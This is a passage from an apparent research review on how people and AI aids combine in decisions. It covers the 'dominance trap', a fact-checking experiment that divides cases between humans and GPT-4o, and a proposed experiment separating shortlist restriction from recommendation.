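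Campagner and colleagues describe another obstacle, which they call the "dominance trap". In seven clinical cases, they found that people can become less likely to correct the AI when it has a large advantage, even though it still makes errors. The AI's advantage is not always the problem, however. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared teams that checked whether quantitative social science could be reproduced. Teams that let AI lead did worse than teams it only assisted, and the assisted teams did no better than teams working without AI.

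Agarwal and colleagues did beat both people and AI by dividing the cases between them. They first asked 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each, showing them GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true. If the AI's probability is x, someone who always follows it will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.

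People did better than they would have by following the AI only when x was between 0.33 and 0.69. At 0.5, where the AI's answer was no better than a coin toss, they were right 62% of the time. Outside that range, the AI was more confident and following it would have been more accurate. The researchers used these results to predict which arrangements would work best, then tested five on new participants.

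| Arrangement | Accuracy | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People with the AI's exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People with one of three probabilities (low, middling or high) | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

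The AI alone would have scored about 73.3%, so people who saw its probability and decided every case themselves did not beat it. The last arrangement beat the AI by 1.6 points (p < 0.001). Almost all of that gain came from deciding who should handle each case. Showing people the AI's estimate for the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

The fact-checkers used the AI too little because they overrated their own information. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. The flight simulator participants followed the aid too much, but they received instructions about gauges they had little time to watch. The fact-checkers received a probability, had time to search the web and had to enter a probability of their own. Any of these differences might explain the opposite results.

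The gain from dividing cases between people and AI may not last as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best arrangement would still send some statements to people, but would be negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The estimate assumes that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

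### Separating restriction from recommendation

None of these experiments shows how much of a restricted set's benefit comes from the restriction and how much from the information in the shortlist. An experimenter could separate them with four groups that see the same shortlist for every case:

| | Any option allowed | Only the shortlist allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No option recommended | Highlighting alone | Restriction alone |
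| One option recommended | Recommendation alone | Recommendation and restriction |

All four displays would fade the options outside the shortlist and show the shortlisted options in random order, so that their position did not hint at the best one. People in the left-hand column could still choose a faded option, so comparing the columns would measure the effect of restriction. Comparing the rows would measure the effect of recommending one option. Comparing the four groups with a fifth group that had no aid, and with the aid's own score, would show whether any arrangement achieved complementarity.

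The experimenter could vary list length separately by adding two or three wrong options to the shortlist in a random half of the cases. The shortlist should also omit the right answer in some cases, preferably because the aid itself made an error. Participants restricted to the shortlist cannot get these cases right, but the other groups would show how often people find an answer outside it.

The experiment would have to be large. In the earlier invented example for image labelling, people scored 88.4% with a restricted set and 87.5% with an advisory one. Detecting a difference that small with 80% power would take nearly 600 people per group, each judging 40 cases, before allowing for clustering. Fewer people would be needed if each worked both with and without the restriction. Researchers could then use the first half of each session to check whether experience of one condition affected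 results in the other.

The experimenter should also record how long each decision takes and repeat part of the experiment with a deadline. Restriction might save time by giving people fewer options to compare, or it might have little effect once the aid recommends one. If people who receive a recommendation rarely look outside the shortlist, a designer could leave them free to do so with little loss of accuracy. That would also preserve their power to override the aid, as Article 14 of the AI Act requires.
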